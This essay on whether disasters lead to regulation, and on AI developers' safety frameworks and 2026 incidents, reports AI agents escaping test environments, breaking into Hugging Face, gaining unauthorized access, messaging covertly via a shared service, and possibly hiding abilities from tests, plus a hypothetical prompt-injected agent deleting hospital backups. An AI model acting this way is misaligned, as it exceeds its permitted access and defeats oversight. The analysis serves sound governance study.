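In 1937 an American company could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee did so with a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections that patients took as tablets or powder. A salesman reported that customers wanted a liquid, so the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. Seventy-one adults and 34 children died, according to *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* in The Scientist.

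Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was lethal. AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* adds that doctors had warned about the lack of safety research on sulfanilamide itself. That summer the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) surveyed the drug's manufacturers, and an outline for regulating it followed, but too late to stop the elixir. Other drugs had also proved dangerous, including dinitrophenol, which had killed and blinded people for several years without leading to a new law.

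FDA inspectors recovered most of the elixir, which the agency could seize only because it was misbranded. The name "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to act.

A bill to replace the old law had been before Congress since June 1933. By 1937 its supporters and opponents had settled most of their disagreements, but the bill had stalled. Congress passed it in June 1938, eight months after the poisonings came to light, with an added section that required companies to show a new drug was safe before selling it.

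Cavers, one of the bill's drafters, described its passage as more complicated than a response to public outrage. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, he wrote that over the five years there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The fight was over how strong it would be. He also thought the public knew almost nothing about the bill. By his count, the *New York Times* put it on the front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the bill became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Cavers blamed the public's ignorance on newspapers' fear of losing advertising, but admitted he was a biased judge.

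Newspapers and radio did report the deaths, but people could have been horrified by them without knowing that a bill existed. The poisonings probably hastened the law and certainly shaped its rules on new drugs, but if Cavers was right, Congress would have passed some law anyway. Carpenter and Sin reexamined the same law in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) because scholars so often assert that regulation follows tragedy. They complained that the belief was so common that hardly anyone had tested it.

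### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The 1938 law later helped prevent a much larger disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of severe birth defects in countries where it was sold, mainly in Europe. Its American distributor had to apply to the FDA before selling it, and a reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of safety until news of the birth defects arrived. Some American doctors had given out samples, but the drug never went on general sale in the United States.

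For the United States this was close to a near miss, and Congress responded with the Drug Amendments of 1962. Again a bill was already pending. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent several years investigating the drug industry, at first mainly over high prices. The best-known change required companies to prove that a drug worked. This would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it did work as a sedative. A more relevant change required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold. Previously, a drug could go on sale if the agency failed to object in time.

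Kingdon's account explains the mismatch better than the idea that lawmakers study a disaster and then design a remedy. Kefauver had a solution ready, and thalidomide gave him the attention and votes to pass it. AI bills already pending when the first disaster occurs might pass the same way, whether or not they address what went wrong.

### From Three Mile Island to Fukushima

On March 28, 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Misled by their instruments, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation got out, but about 140,000 people left the area.

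Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. The presidential commission on the accident found that an engineer at the company that supplied both reactors had warned in an internal memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. Nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

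After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the federal regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO wrote operating standards, inspected plants and compared their performance, which put managers under pressure from their peers. The companies had good reason to cooperate, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. No treaty followed, because the damage stayed inside one country and its own regulator could fix the faults.

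When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, Soviet specialists had known for about three years that inserting its control rods could briefly raise its power, but they had not corrected the flaw. Radioactive material drifted across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and it gave a full account only in August.

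By late September, countries had adopted two binding treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which the Soviet Union already belonged. One requires governments to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and the other arranges emergency help. The IAEA could move this fast because it already had expert staff, an established forum and nonbinding guidelines on both subjects, published in 1984 and 1985. Nuclear operators around the world later formed an association modeled on INPO.

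The 1986 nuclear treaties were adopted quickly, but they covered only what governments should do after an accident. Countries did not adopt a treaty on running reactors safely until 1994, and it left each government to supervise its own plants. Warnings and mutual aid cost little and take away almost none of a government's control. After an AI disaster, governments might likewise agree within months to report incidents to one another but take many years to agree on limits to what developers may build.

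In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant, and the accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator the following year. Internationally, governments adopted only a nonbinding action plan, and in 2015 they declined to add stricter design requirements to the 1994 treaty. One likely reason is that the notification and assistance treaties already existed. Another is that most of the damage on land fell on Japan, so other governments had less cause to accept new obligations.

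### Two oil spills

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for years. In 1986 it had created a fund to pay for cleanups but had not authorized anyone to spend the money. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act, which became law in August 1990, authorized spending from the fund, required plans for responding to spills and phased in double hulls for tankers.

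The next major American spill came in April 2010, when a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, almost 20 times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled. The government broke up the agency that oversaw offshore drilling. But the 1990 law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages, excluding cleanup costs, at $75 million in most cases, and bills to raise that cap failed. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists Deepwater Horizon, with a question mark, as a case of limited or cosmetic change.

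Balleisen, a historian at Duke University, lists several factors that affect whether a crisis leads to significant or cosmetic change. They include whether the government was already invested in a reform that opponents had blocked, how severe the harm was, and whether there were clear villains and victims. A series of crises has more effect than a single one. How close people feel to the crisis also matters, and this depends on technology and institutions as well as distance. An AI developer whose rival has had an accident could therefore weaken the pressure for new rules by arguing that its own system works differently.

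### Disasters that changed little

Case studies cannot show how often disasters lead to reform. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) looked for a general pattern across 85 countries. Between 2007 and 2015, governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 kinds of action against disasters. The researchers calculated how much each country's average score rose from the first half of those years to the second. They compared the rise with the number of floods, earthquakes, storms and other hazards that struck the country in the first half, and with the resulting deaths, economic losses and people affected. They measured the hazards and their effects against each country's own history, so that an unusually bad period would stand out even in a normally safe country.

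The study found no general link. The correlation was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Chile and Japan, both rich countries, suffered economic losses well above their usual level. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise of any country, while Japan's did not change, even though the period included the 2011 tsunami.

Japan's unchanged score also shows a weakness in the data, because the 22 kinds of action did not capture the replacement of its nuclear regulator. Governments graded themselves and may have interpreted the scale differently. The comparison could also miss quick reforms. If a country had an earthquake in 2008 and improved its building rules by 2010, its first score would already include part of the improvement. The comparison could miss slow reforms too, since Balleisen notes that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more. The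 study is good evidence that disasters do not automatically lead to reform, but it does not show that they have no effect on policy.

Disasters can attract enormous attention and still change little when people disagree about the remedy. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings. After each one, opposing groups promote their own explanations and solutions, partly to keep the other side's off the agenda. AI policy could stall in the same way if, after an accident, one side blames the model and the other blames the customer who gave it too much access.

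Even a new law is weak evidence that a government has learned something. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters increase funding for existing programs without examining whether those programs work. The abstract of Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues' *Policy Shock*, a volume on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes responses ranging from "cosmetically masking inaction" to tighter standards and reorganized agencies.

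### When a disaster leads to a treaty

Treaties are harder to pass than national laws because governments must agree with rivals. Comparing a few well-known warning shots suggests several conditions that might help: harm that crosses borders, an international body able to bring governments together, agreement about the cause, a ready solution, and governments with compatible interests. The table leaves out the last condition because it is hard to judge separately from the result.

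| Event | Serious harm across borders | International body | Agreed cause | Solution ready | Binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Yes | Yes | For national use | None |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Limited | Yes | Yes | Partly | None |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Yes, but weak | No | Partly | One, adopted in 2025 |

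Only Chernobyl met all four conditions, and it led to the fastest treaties. Governments took more than three years to negotiate the COVID-19 treaty, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. But four famous cases are not enough to show which conditions matter, since cross-border harm alone would explain which events led to treaties. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows the outcomes, and may be more likely to call a solution "ready" if governments later adopted it.

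*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British policy institute Chatham House, applies the same approach to AI. It argues that a crisis may be the only way to break the deadlock, and recommends that governments draft treaty frameworks now for rapid use later. It bases its lessons mainly on three case studies. In Chatham House's view, the 2008 financial crisis led to sweeping reform because of four conditions that COVID-19 did not meet: the crisis harmed all the major economies alike, they had institutions in place, they understood the cause, and a few actors held most of the authority.

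The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 is the closest of these cases to an AI incident. Within a day, ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. About a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service found files encrypted, and the attack cost the service £92 million. The attackers used a known software flaw. Britain afterward centralized its response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to very little international regulation. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of any institution with the authority or prepared procedures to act.

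With three cases and four conditions, almost any combination of the conditions could explain the results. Chatham House chose cases that differed from one another and does not present them as representative. Chernobyl also fits the conditions poorly, because the harm fell most heavily on the Soviet Union, yet two treaties followed within months. Still, the advice to draft agreements in advance rests on more than these three cases. In the drug and Chernobyl cases, people had prepared much of the text before the disaster, and little is lost if a draft agreement goes unused.

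### Rules that fit the last disaster

After a disaster, lawmakers can write rules that would have prevented it but do little about the next one. The Oil Pollution Act banned from Alaska's Prince William Sound any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons since March 22, 1989, two days before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there. This kept the *Exxon Valdez* out of the sound. The double hulls the Act required made tankers safer, but they could not prevent a blowout on the seabed.

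The drug law of 1938 held up better because its main remedy was general. It required evidence that any new drug was safe, which gave the FDA power over dangers that nobody had yet thought of. If Congress had only banned diethylene glycol from medicines, thalidomide might have gone on sale across the United States. A regulator would face the same choice if an AI agent deleted a hospital's backups because of an instruction in a referral letter. It could forbid agents to read referral letters, or it could require developers to show that an agent ignores outsiders' instructions before anyone lets it delete files, which would also cover instructions in emails and invoices.

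Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, found signs of this narrowness. Of the 3,604 protective measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019, 47% addressed a type of disaster that had recently struck the city's region, 17% addressed other types and 16% improved general preparedness. Cities in regions with more frequent disasters took fewer measures against types they had not recently experienced, even after the researchers allowed for city size, political stability and several other factors.

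After the researchers made those adjustments, more frequent disasters did not lead to more measures against the same type of disaster. Frequent disasters therefore seem to have narrowed cities' attention without making them do more overall. The data cannot prove this, because cities that flood often may differ in other ways. Preparing for a familiar danger is also often sensible. The finding is still discouraging for unprecedented failures, because it implies that a city that has just been flooded would be less likely to prepare for anything new.

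Balleisen recommends that governments responding to a crisis consider the full range of policies and the new risks each might create, and plan to review the rules they choose. He also raises the idea of a permanent investigation agency, like the one that examines American transport accidents. Such an agency would already have investigators and legal powers when a new kind of accident occurred, and it could check later whether anyone had followed its advice.

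### Starting from the laws

Most histories of regulation start with an important law and work back to the disaster behind it, which makes disasters seem more likely to lead to laws than they are. Suppose a country has 100 serious disasters in a century and passes 25 major safety laws, 20 of them soon after a disaster. A historian who studies the laws will find that 80% of them followed disasters. But a regulator deciding whether to wait for a disaster needs to know the share of disasters that were followed by a law, which is only 20%. Some of those laws would have passed anyway, as Cavers believed of the 1938 act, so the disasters' effect would be even smaller.

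In *Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter of their edited volume, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they studied cases in which regulatory change typically followed a crisis, because they wanted to know how it happens rather than whether it does. They suggest that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may be crises that did not lead to significant regulatory change, although Katrina did persuade Californians to pay for flood control. They also cite the American acid rain program of 1990 as a major rule that did not need a crisis.

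Historians of finance disagree about how many financial laws come from crises. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) argues that a wide range of events has prompted these laws and rejects the idea that crises drive most of them. Romano, in *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, compared important banking laws passed after crises with others passed in calmer times. The crisis laws came amid heavier press coverage, and often from Congresses whose majorities could make large changes without the other party's support. Both findings could be true if legislators can regulate without a crisis but pass more sweeping laws, though not necessarily better ones, when they have one.

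Chatham House writes that international rules have "rarely emerged from foresight alone". That may be so, but successful foresight is easy to overlook because the disaster it prevents never happens. The 1938 drug law kept thalidomide off the US market, for example, but the harm this prevented is known only because other countries sold the drug. There are also clear exceptions, such as the first ozone treaty, which governments signed in March 1985, two months before scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole.

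The case for waiting depends heavily on the share of disasters that lead to effective rules. In the earlier model, a 90% chance of a warning shot limited worthwhile spending on a defense to about $12 million if people always acted on the warning. If they acted on only one warning in five, the limit would rise to about $84 million. Nobody knows the share for AI, and nobody can estimate it from histories of famous laws, because these leave out most of the disasters after which nothing changed.

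## What AI developers and deployers have and have not prepared for

Developers of the most advanced AI models have written some rules for themselves without waiting for a disaster. Around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul, they promised to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, known as frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies have published them, while six others that made the promise have not. Most of the harms these frameworks cover have never happened, so the frameworks are a fairly direct record of what developers say they will do about unprecedented failures.

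### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework begins with a list of dangers. Most companies track two to four, chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control over the AI itself. For each danger, the company describes a level of ability that would make a model much riskier. It then makes an if-then commitment to have specific safeguards in place if tests show that a model has reached that level. Under a strict framework, a company that cannot provide the safeguards must stop training the model or hold back its release.

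The hospital could write a small framework for its own agent. If the agent obeys more than one in 1,000 hidden sentences in tests, it would not be allowed to delete files until a filter catches 99% of those sentences. Suppose attackers send 100 letters a year containing hidden sentences, and the agent obeys half of the hidden sentences that reach it. About one letter a year would get past the filter, so the hospital would still lose its backups about once every two years. To tell whether 99% is enough, the managers need to estimate how often attacks will come and decide how much loss they will accept.

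Some safeguards protect a model from theft, for instance by restricting who can access the files that contain it. Others, such as filters on questions and answers, stop customers from misusing it. Guarding against loss of control requires showing that the model will not act against its developer's wishes, which is an open research problem.

### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers did the grading for SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework never mentioned the subject, to 100%, if its treatment was exemplary. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider"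 it. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave the four parts of the evaluation equal weight.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Highest-scoring company | All companies' best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying dangers | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Setting acceptable risk and thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards and checks on them | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
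| Who decides and who oversees | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. That score is 54% overall, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what a competitor has already promised.

No company said how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but set no probability threshold. Without one, an outsider cannot apply anything like the Hand formula to the company's decisions. No company set a clear numerical standard for its defenses against misuse either, such as the share of attacks a filter must stop.

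The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier proposal led by one of them. They call it aspirational because industries with mature safety practices have had decades to develop them. They also graded what companies had published, and a company may do more or less than that. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without safety documentation, although it had promised in its framework to share test results.

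The scores are generally low, and that finding is more reliable than the ranking. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, another independent rater, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also placed Google DeepMind higher. Those two ratings count things like safety research, while SaferAI assessed only the commitments in each company's framework. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company it ranked third.

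### Why accidents may be poor teachers

Airlines and nuclear plants became safer partly by investigating one accident after another. Stelling and colleagues give four reasons why AI developers may not be able to do the same. Some harms, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon, could be irreversible or global. AI abilities may improve faster than safeguards. A capable model might hide its abilities during tests or evade the restrictions on its use. And companies that expect AI to transform the economy may face strong pressure to put speed first.

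Of these problems, the possibility of irreversible harm matters most to the choice between acting and waiting, because the first incident may not be survivable. In the earlier model of waiting, this possibility lowers the chance of a useful warning. Concealment also lowers that chance, since a dangerous model could produce a clean test record. Competitive pressure is different because it would lead companies to neglect safety even if they could learn a great deal from accidents. People can still learn from smaller failures despite these problems.

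If organizations learn little from accidents, developers should be looking hard for dangers that nobody has listed yet, but their frameworks barely mention this. SaferAI gave nine of the twelve companies a score of zero on committing to search for unknown risks, and gave the other three no more than 10%. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI dedicated a team effort to adding new categories of risk and said its list was almost certainly incomplete. The version SaferAI graded no longer included this. Meta's framework allows for adding entirely new dangers, but only as a result of workshops and exercises, and it doesn't specify how often these take place.

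### Biological weapons: protection before a disaster

Developers have taken costly precautions against at least one listed danger before it caused a disaster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, all its models ran under level 2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding against opportunistic theft. Level 3 is meant to withstand more sophisticated criminals, but not governments.

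Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need AI Safety Level 3 protections. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began putting them in place anyway because it expected that a model released soon afterward might need them. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the protections in May 2025, it still had not determined whether the model was dangerous enough to require them. Anthropic explained that this allowed it to test and refine the protections before they were needed, and that it might remove them if further tests showed the model to be below the threshold.

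Much of the work went into stopping jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Separate AI programs filtered what users typed and what Claude answered, blocking a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks that worked across many questions, and planned to use each one to train better filters. It reported that the filters greatly reduced successful jailbreaks in testing and moderately increased the cost of running the model. They sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

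The company also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Many, such as requiring two people to approve access, were standard practice at other security-conscious organizations. A newer one limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model. A thief copying a one-terabyte model at one megabyte per second would need more than 11 days, giving the company time to notice.

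OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. According to its system card, OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" biological capability and turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies were responding to the risk that someone would use AI in a biological attack, rather than to an attack that had already happened. AI was a new route to an old danger, since people had made and used biological weapons long before it existed. The precautions were also narrow. Anthropic states that its level 3 measures for deployed models are not meant to address anything outside those four kinds of weapon, so they would not stop an AI system from acting on a sentence in a referral letter and deleting a hospital's backups.

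### Harmful actions inside the company

Developers use their own models heavily, sometimes before releasing them, to write code and run experiments. Researchers have long warned that a model with unintended goals could use its access to sabotage safety research or copy itself elsewhere. Safeguards against loss of control would cover such behavior, but they were the weakest part of the frameworks' plans for treating risk. The median company scored 6% on these safeguards, and OpenAI scored highest, at 30%.

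Here the companies mostly offered plans to do research. Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case that its models were safe but didn't explain how. Google DeepMind said it was working on approaches and described its thresholds for misaligned models as exploratory. Cohere left out autonomous behavior because it considered studies of it too immature.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. They described the report as practice for obligations that might apply in future, and noted that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with misuse by people. Anthropic therefore had protections in place against outsiders misusing its models while it was still practicing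 how to report on misbehavior by the models themselves.

Outside scrutiny of companies' internal AI use came even later. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four competitors' participation is a sign of preparation, but a pilot can only identify gaps, which the companies still have to close.

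Incidents then exposed some of the gaps. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for testing, and a mistake in another company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during the institute's own tests, which gave it internet access by design. The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, also in July, revealed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

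Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames its incidents on poor operational security and on two tendencies of the models: reasoning their way to a convenient conclusion, and being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had recognized these precursors and described them in documents published with earlier models, but it announced a set of improvements only in the month after the incidents. It may have worked on them before then, but the timing fits the pattern of a company that knew about a failure and increased its efforts after seeing it happen outside a test.

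### Why the two dangers got different treatment

A company can prepare more easily for a new danger when it can copy defenses from an old one. Many of Anthropic's security controls, for example, came from other industries. The evaluation's scores fit this pattern. The best company scored 74% on protecting its models from theft, where it could draw on decades of work in computer security, compared with 40% on preventing misuse and 30% on loss of control. But the evaluation also shows that companies have failed to adopt many established practices from other industries. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, yet the median score on decisions and oversight was only 20%, and seven of the twelve frameworks earned nothing for internal audits.

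Biological risk may also be easier to test. Researchers can give people a laboratory problem and measure how much better they do with a model's help. A misaligned model, however, might recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 even though its tests were inconclusive, so good measurement cannot fully explain why it acted. It did so because its policy required those protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Under an equally strict rule for models used inside the company, a developer that could not rule out misalignment would have to restrict them. OpenAI's framework contains one of the few numerical thresholds in any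 framework, and it concerns AI research rather than weapons. The threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Official attention probably helped as well. Governments have treated biological weapons as a national security issue for decades, and Anthropic's policy committed it to notify the US government if a model needed more than level 2 protection. But the company activated level 3 protection before California passed its law requiring large developers to publish their frameworks. That law also covers internal use, so if official attention drives preparation, plans for internal use should improve over the next few years.

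The remaining difference between a biological filter and restrictions on internal models is whom they burden. The filter inconveniences some customers and uses computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists strong biological safeguards among the company's commercially expensive choices in a reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the filter does little to slow the company's researchers, whereas restrictions on internal models would slow them. Calvin had pointed out that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. If a person had to check every consequential action in those tasks, the company would lose some of the speed it relies on to keep up with competitors.

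The two dangers differ in all these respects, so we cannot tell from the record of a few companies which difference matters most. The neglected committees and auditors suggest that ignorance of what to do is not the main obstacle. A more likely obstacle is that preparing would slow research, as the theory of competition would predict. Amodei's reply gives a further reason why the biological safeguards were strong by 2026. Trials had produced worrying results, and people had apparently tried to misuse Claude for weapons, though the company says it blocked these attempts. The company did not have these precursors to go on when it first turned on level 3.

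### Promises withdrawn and steps taken

A framework helps only if the company keeps it when its models approach a threshold. While Stelling and colleagues were grading companies' frameworks, two companies revised theirs and made them vaguer. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. The final version, from August, dropped the outside tests and said that xAI "may" notify law enforcement. It also omitted the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, which Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded.

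Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave twice the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example in its definition of a dangerous acceleration of AI research. The newer definition is only that progress would be substantially faster than in the past. The newer framework also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar clauses. If each developer measures itself against the others, a careless release by one lowers the standard for all of them.

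Anthropic made the most prominent change in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy removed the commitments to pause unilaterally. The version that SaferAI had graded committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not provide the required safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic, unlike the other two companies, published a long explanation. Calvin listed the change among the company's failings, along with a separate compliance framework that he said had no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

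According to the theory of waiting, flexibility is valuable when a company expects to learn more, and a rigid promise made in 2023 could have forced a pause over a badly chosen threshold. But the promise was most useful when the company would be most tempted to break it, with a competitor close behind and no incident to point to. Once the promise is gone, outsiders have to judge each decision separately.

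Anthropic now publishes periodic reports on the risk from its models. The February edition claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR (2026) examined that claim and did not think the report adequately supported it. In the August edition, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August edition for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

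Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Their review was fairly brief and relied on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing. If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, that reassurance no longer applies once a more capable model replaces it, much as the hospital's clean record no longer applied once it changed agents.

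In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An if-then commitment does little if the company and its reviewer cannot agree on whether its condition has been met. Outsiders are poorly placed to settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

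On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Lotz (2026) reported the announcement in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, as part of a follow-up to Amodei's September call for a slowdown in AI development. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible fear of one, had led to the decision, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

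Six weeks is a long delay in an industry where, by his account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer three months ahead of its nearest competitor would lose nearly half its lead. This may not be a clear case of acting without an incident, though. No particular event set off the delay, but Anthropic had disclosed several incidents that summer, and they almost certainly affected its thinking about security.

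The effect on when dangerous AI arrives may be slight. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days' delay in dangerous capabilities, based on a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low. Pretraining would start later, but the company's other research would continue.

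Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland expects this to matter more. If applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggested as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are all medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland's group favors a much longer slowdown.

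Whether Anthropic prepared better depends on how it used the six-week delay, not on the delay's length. If the company made its next model much harder to steal, the time was well spent even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it did. Anthropic also chose the delay itself, so it can choose when to end it.

### What deployers have done

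There is much less reliable evidence about deployers than about developers. The laws and promises that led developers to publish frameworks do not require hospitals or banks that use their models to do the same, and many polls on companies' readiness for AI failures come from firms that sell help preparing for them. A useful survey would cover whether an organization has tested its agents with hostile instructions, rehearsed switching them off, and budgeted for either. Asking only whether it has an AI policy would reveal little, because a hospital could have a policy but no offline backups.

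Deployers can act early when the danger is familiar. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws using AI models, according to The Next Web, and news of them leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, but no mass attacks.

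The absence of a mass attack does not prove that the restrictions worked, since attackers might have done little anyway. But the organizations had good reason to act before they knew whether an attack would come. Although AI made the threat faster, it was still familiar, because they had seen attackers exploit similar flaws many times. They also had a specific warning that came with a fix, and they could restore access within days if the alarm proved false.

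The hospital has few of these advantages. It has no history of agents deleting backups and may have no way to hear about close calls elsewhere. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, used public information to assess 24 countries' readiness for AI risks. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In most of the others, a technician who pulled a cable just in time to stop an agent from deleting backups would have no established place to report it, and the next hospital would have to discover the flaw on its own.

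## What the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident shows

Warnings can also get lost inside a single company. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. OpenAI later published an almost day-by-day account of what its staff had noticed beforehand and what they had decided to do.

### Six weeks of warnings

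In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an AI agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, although the company had meant to prevent both. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a hacking test and learned that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

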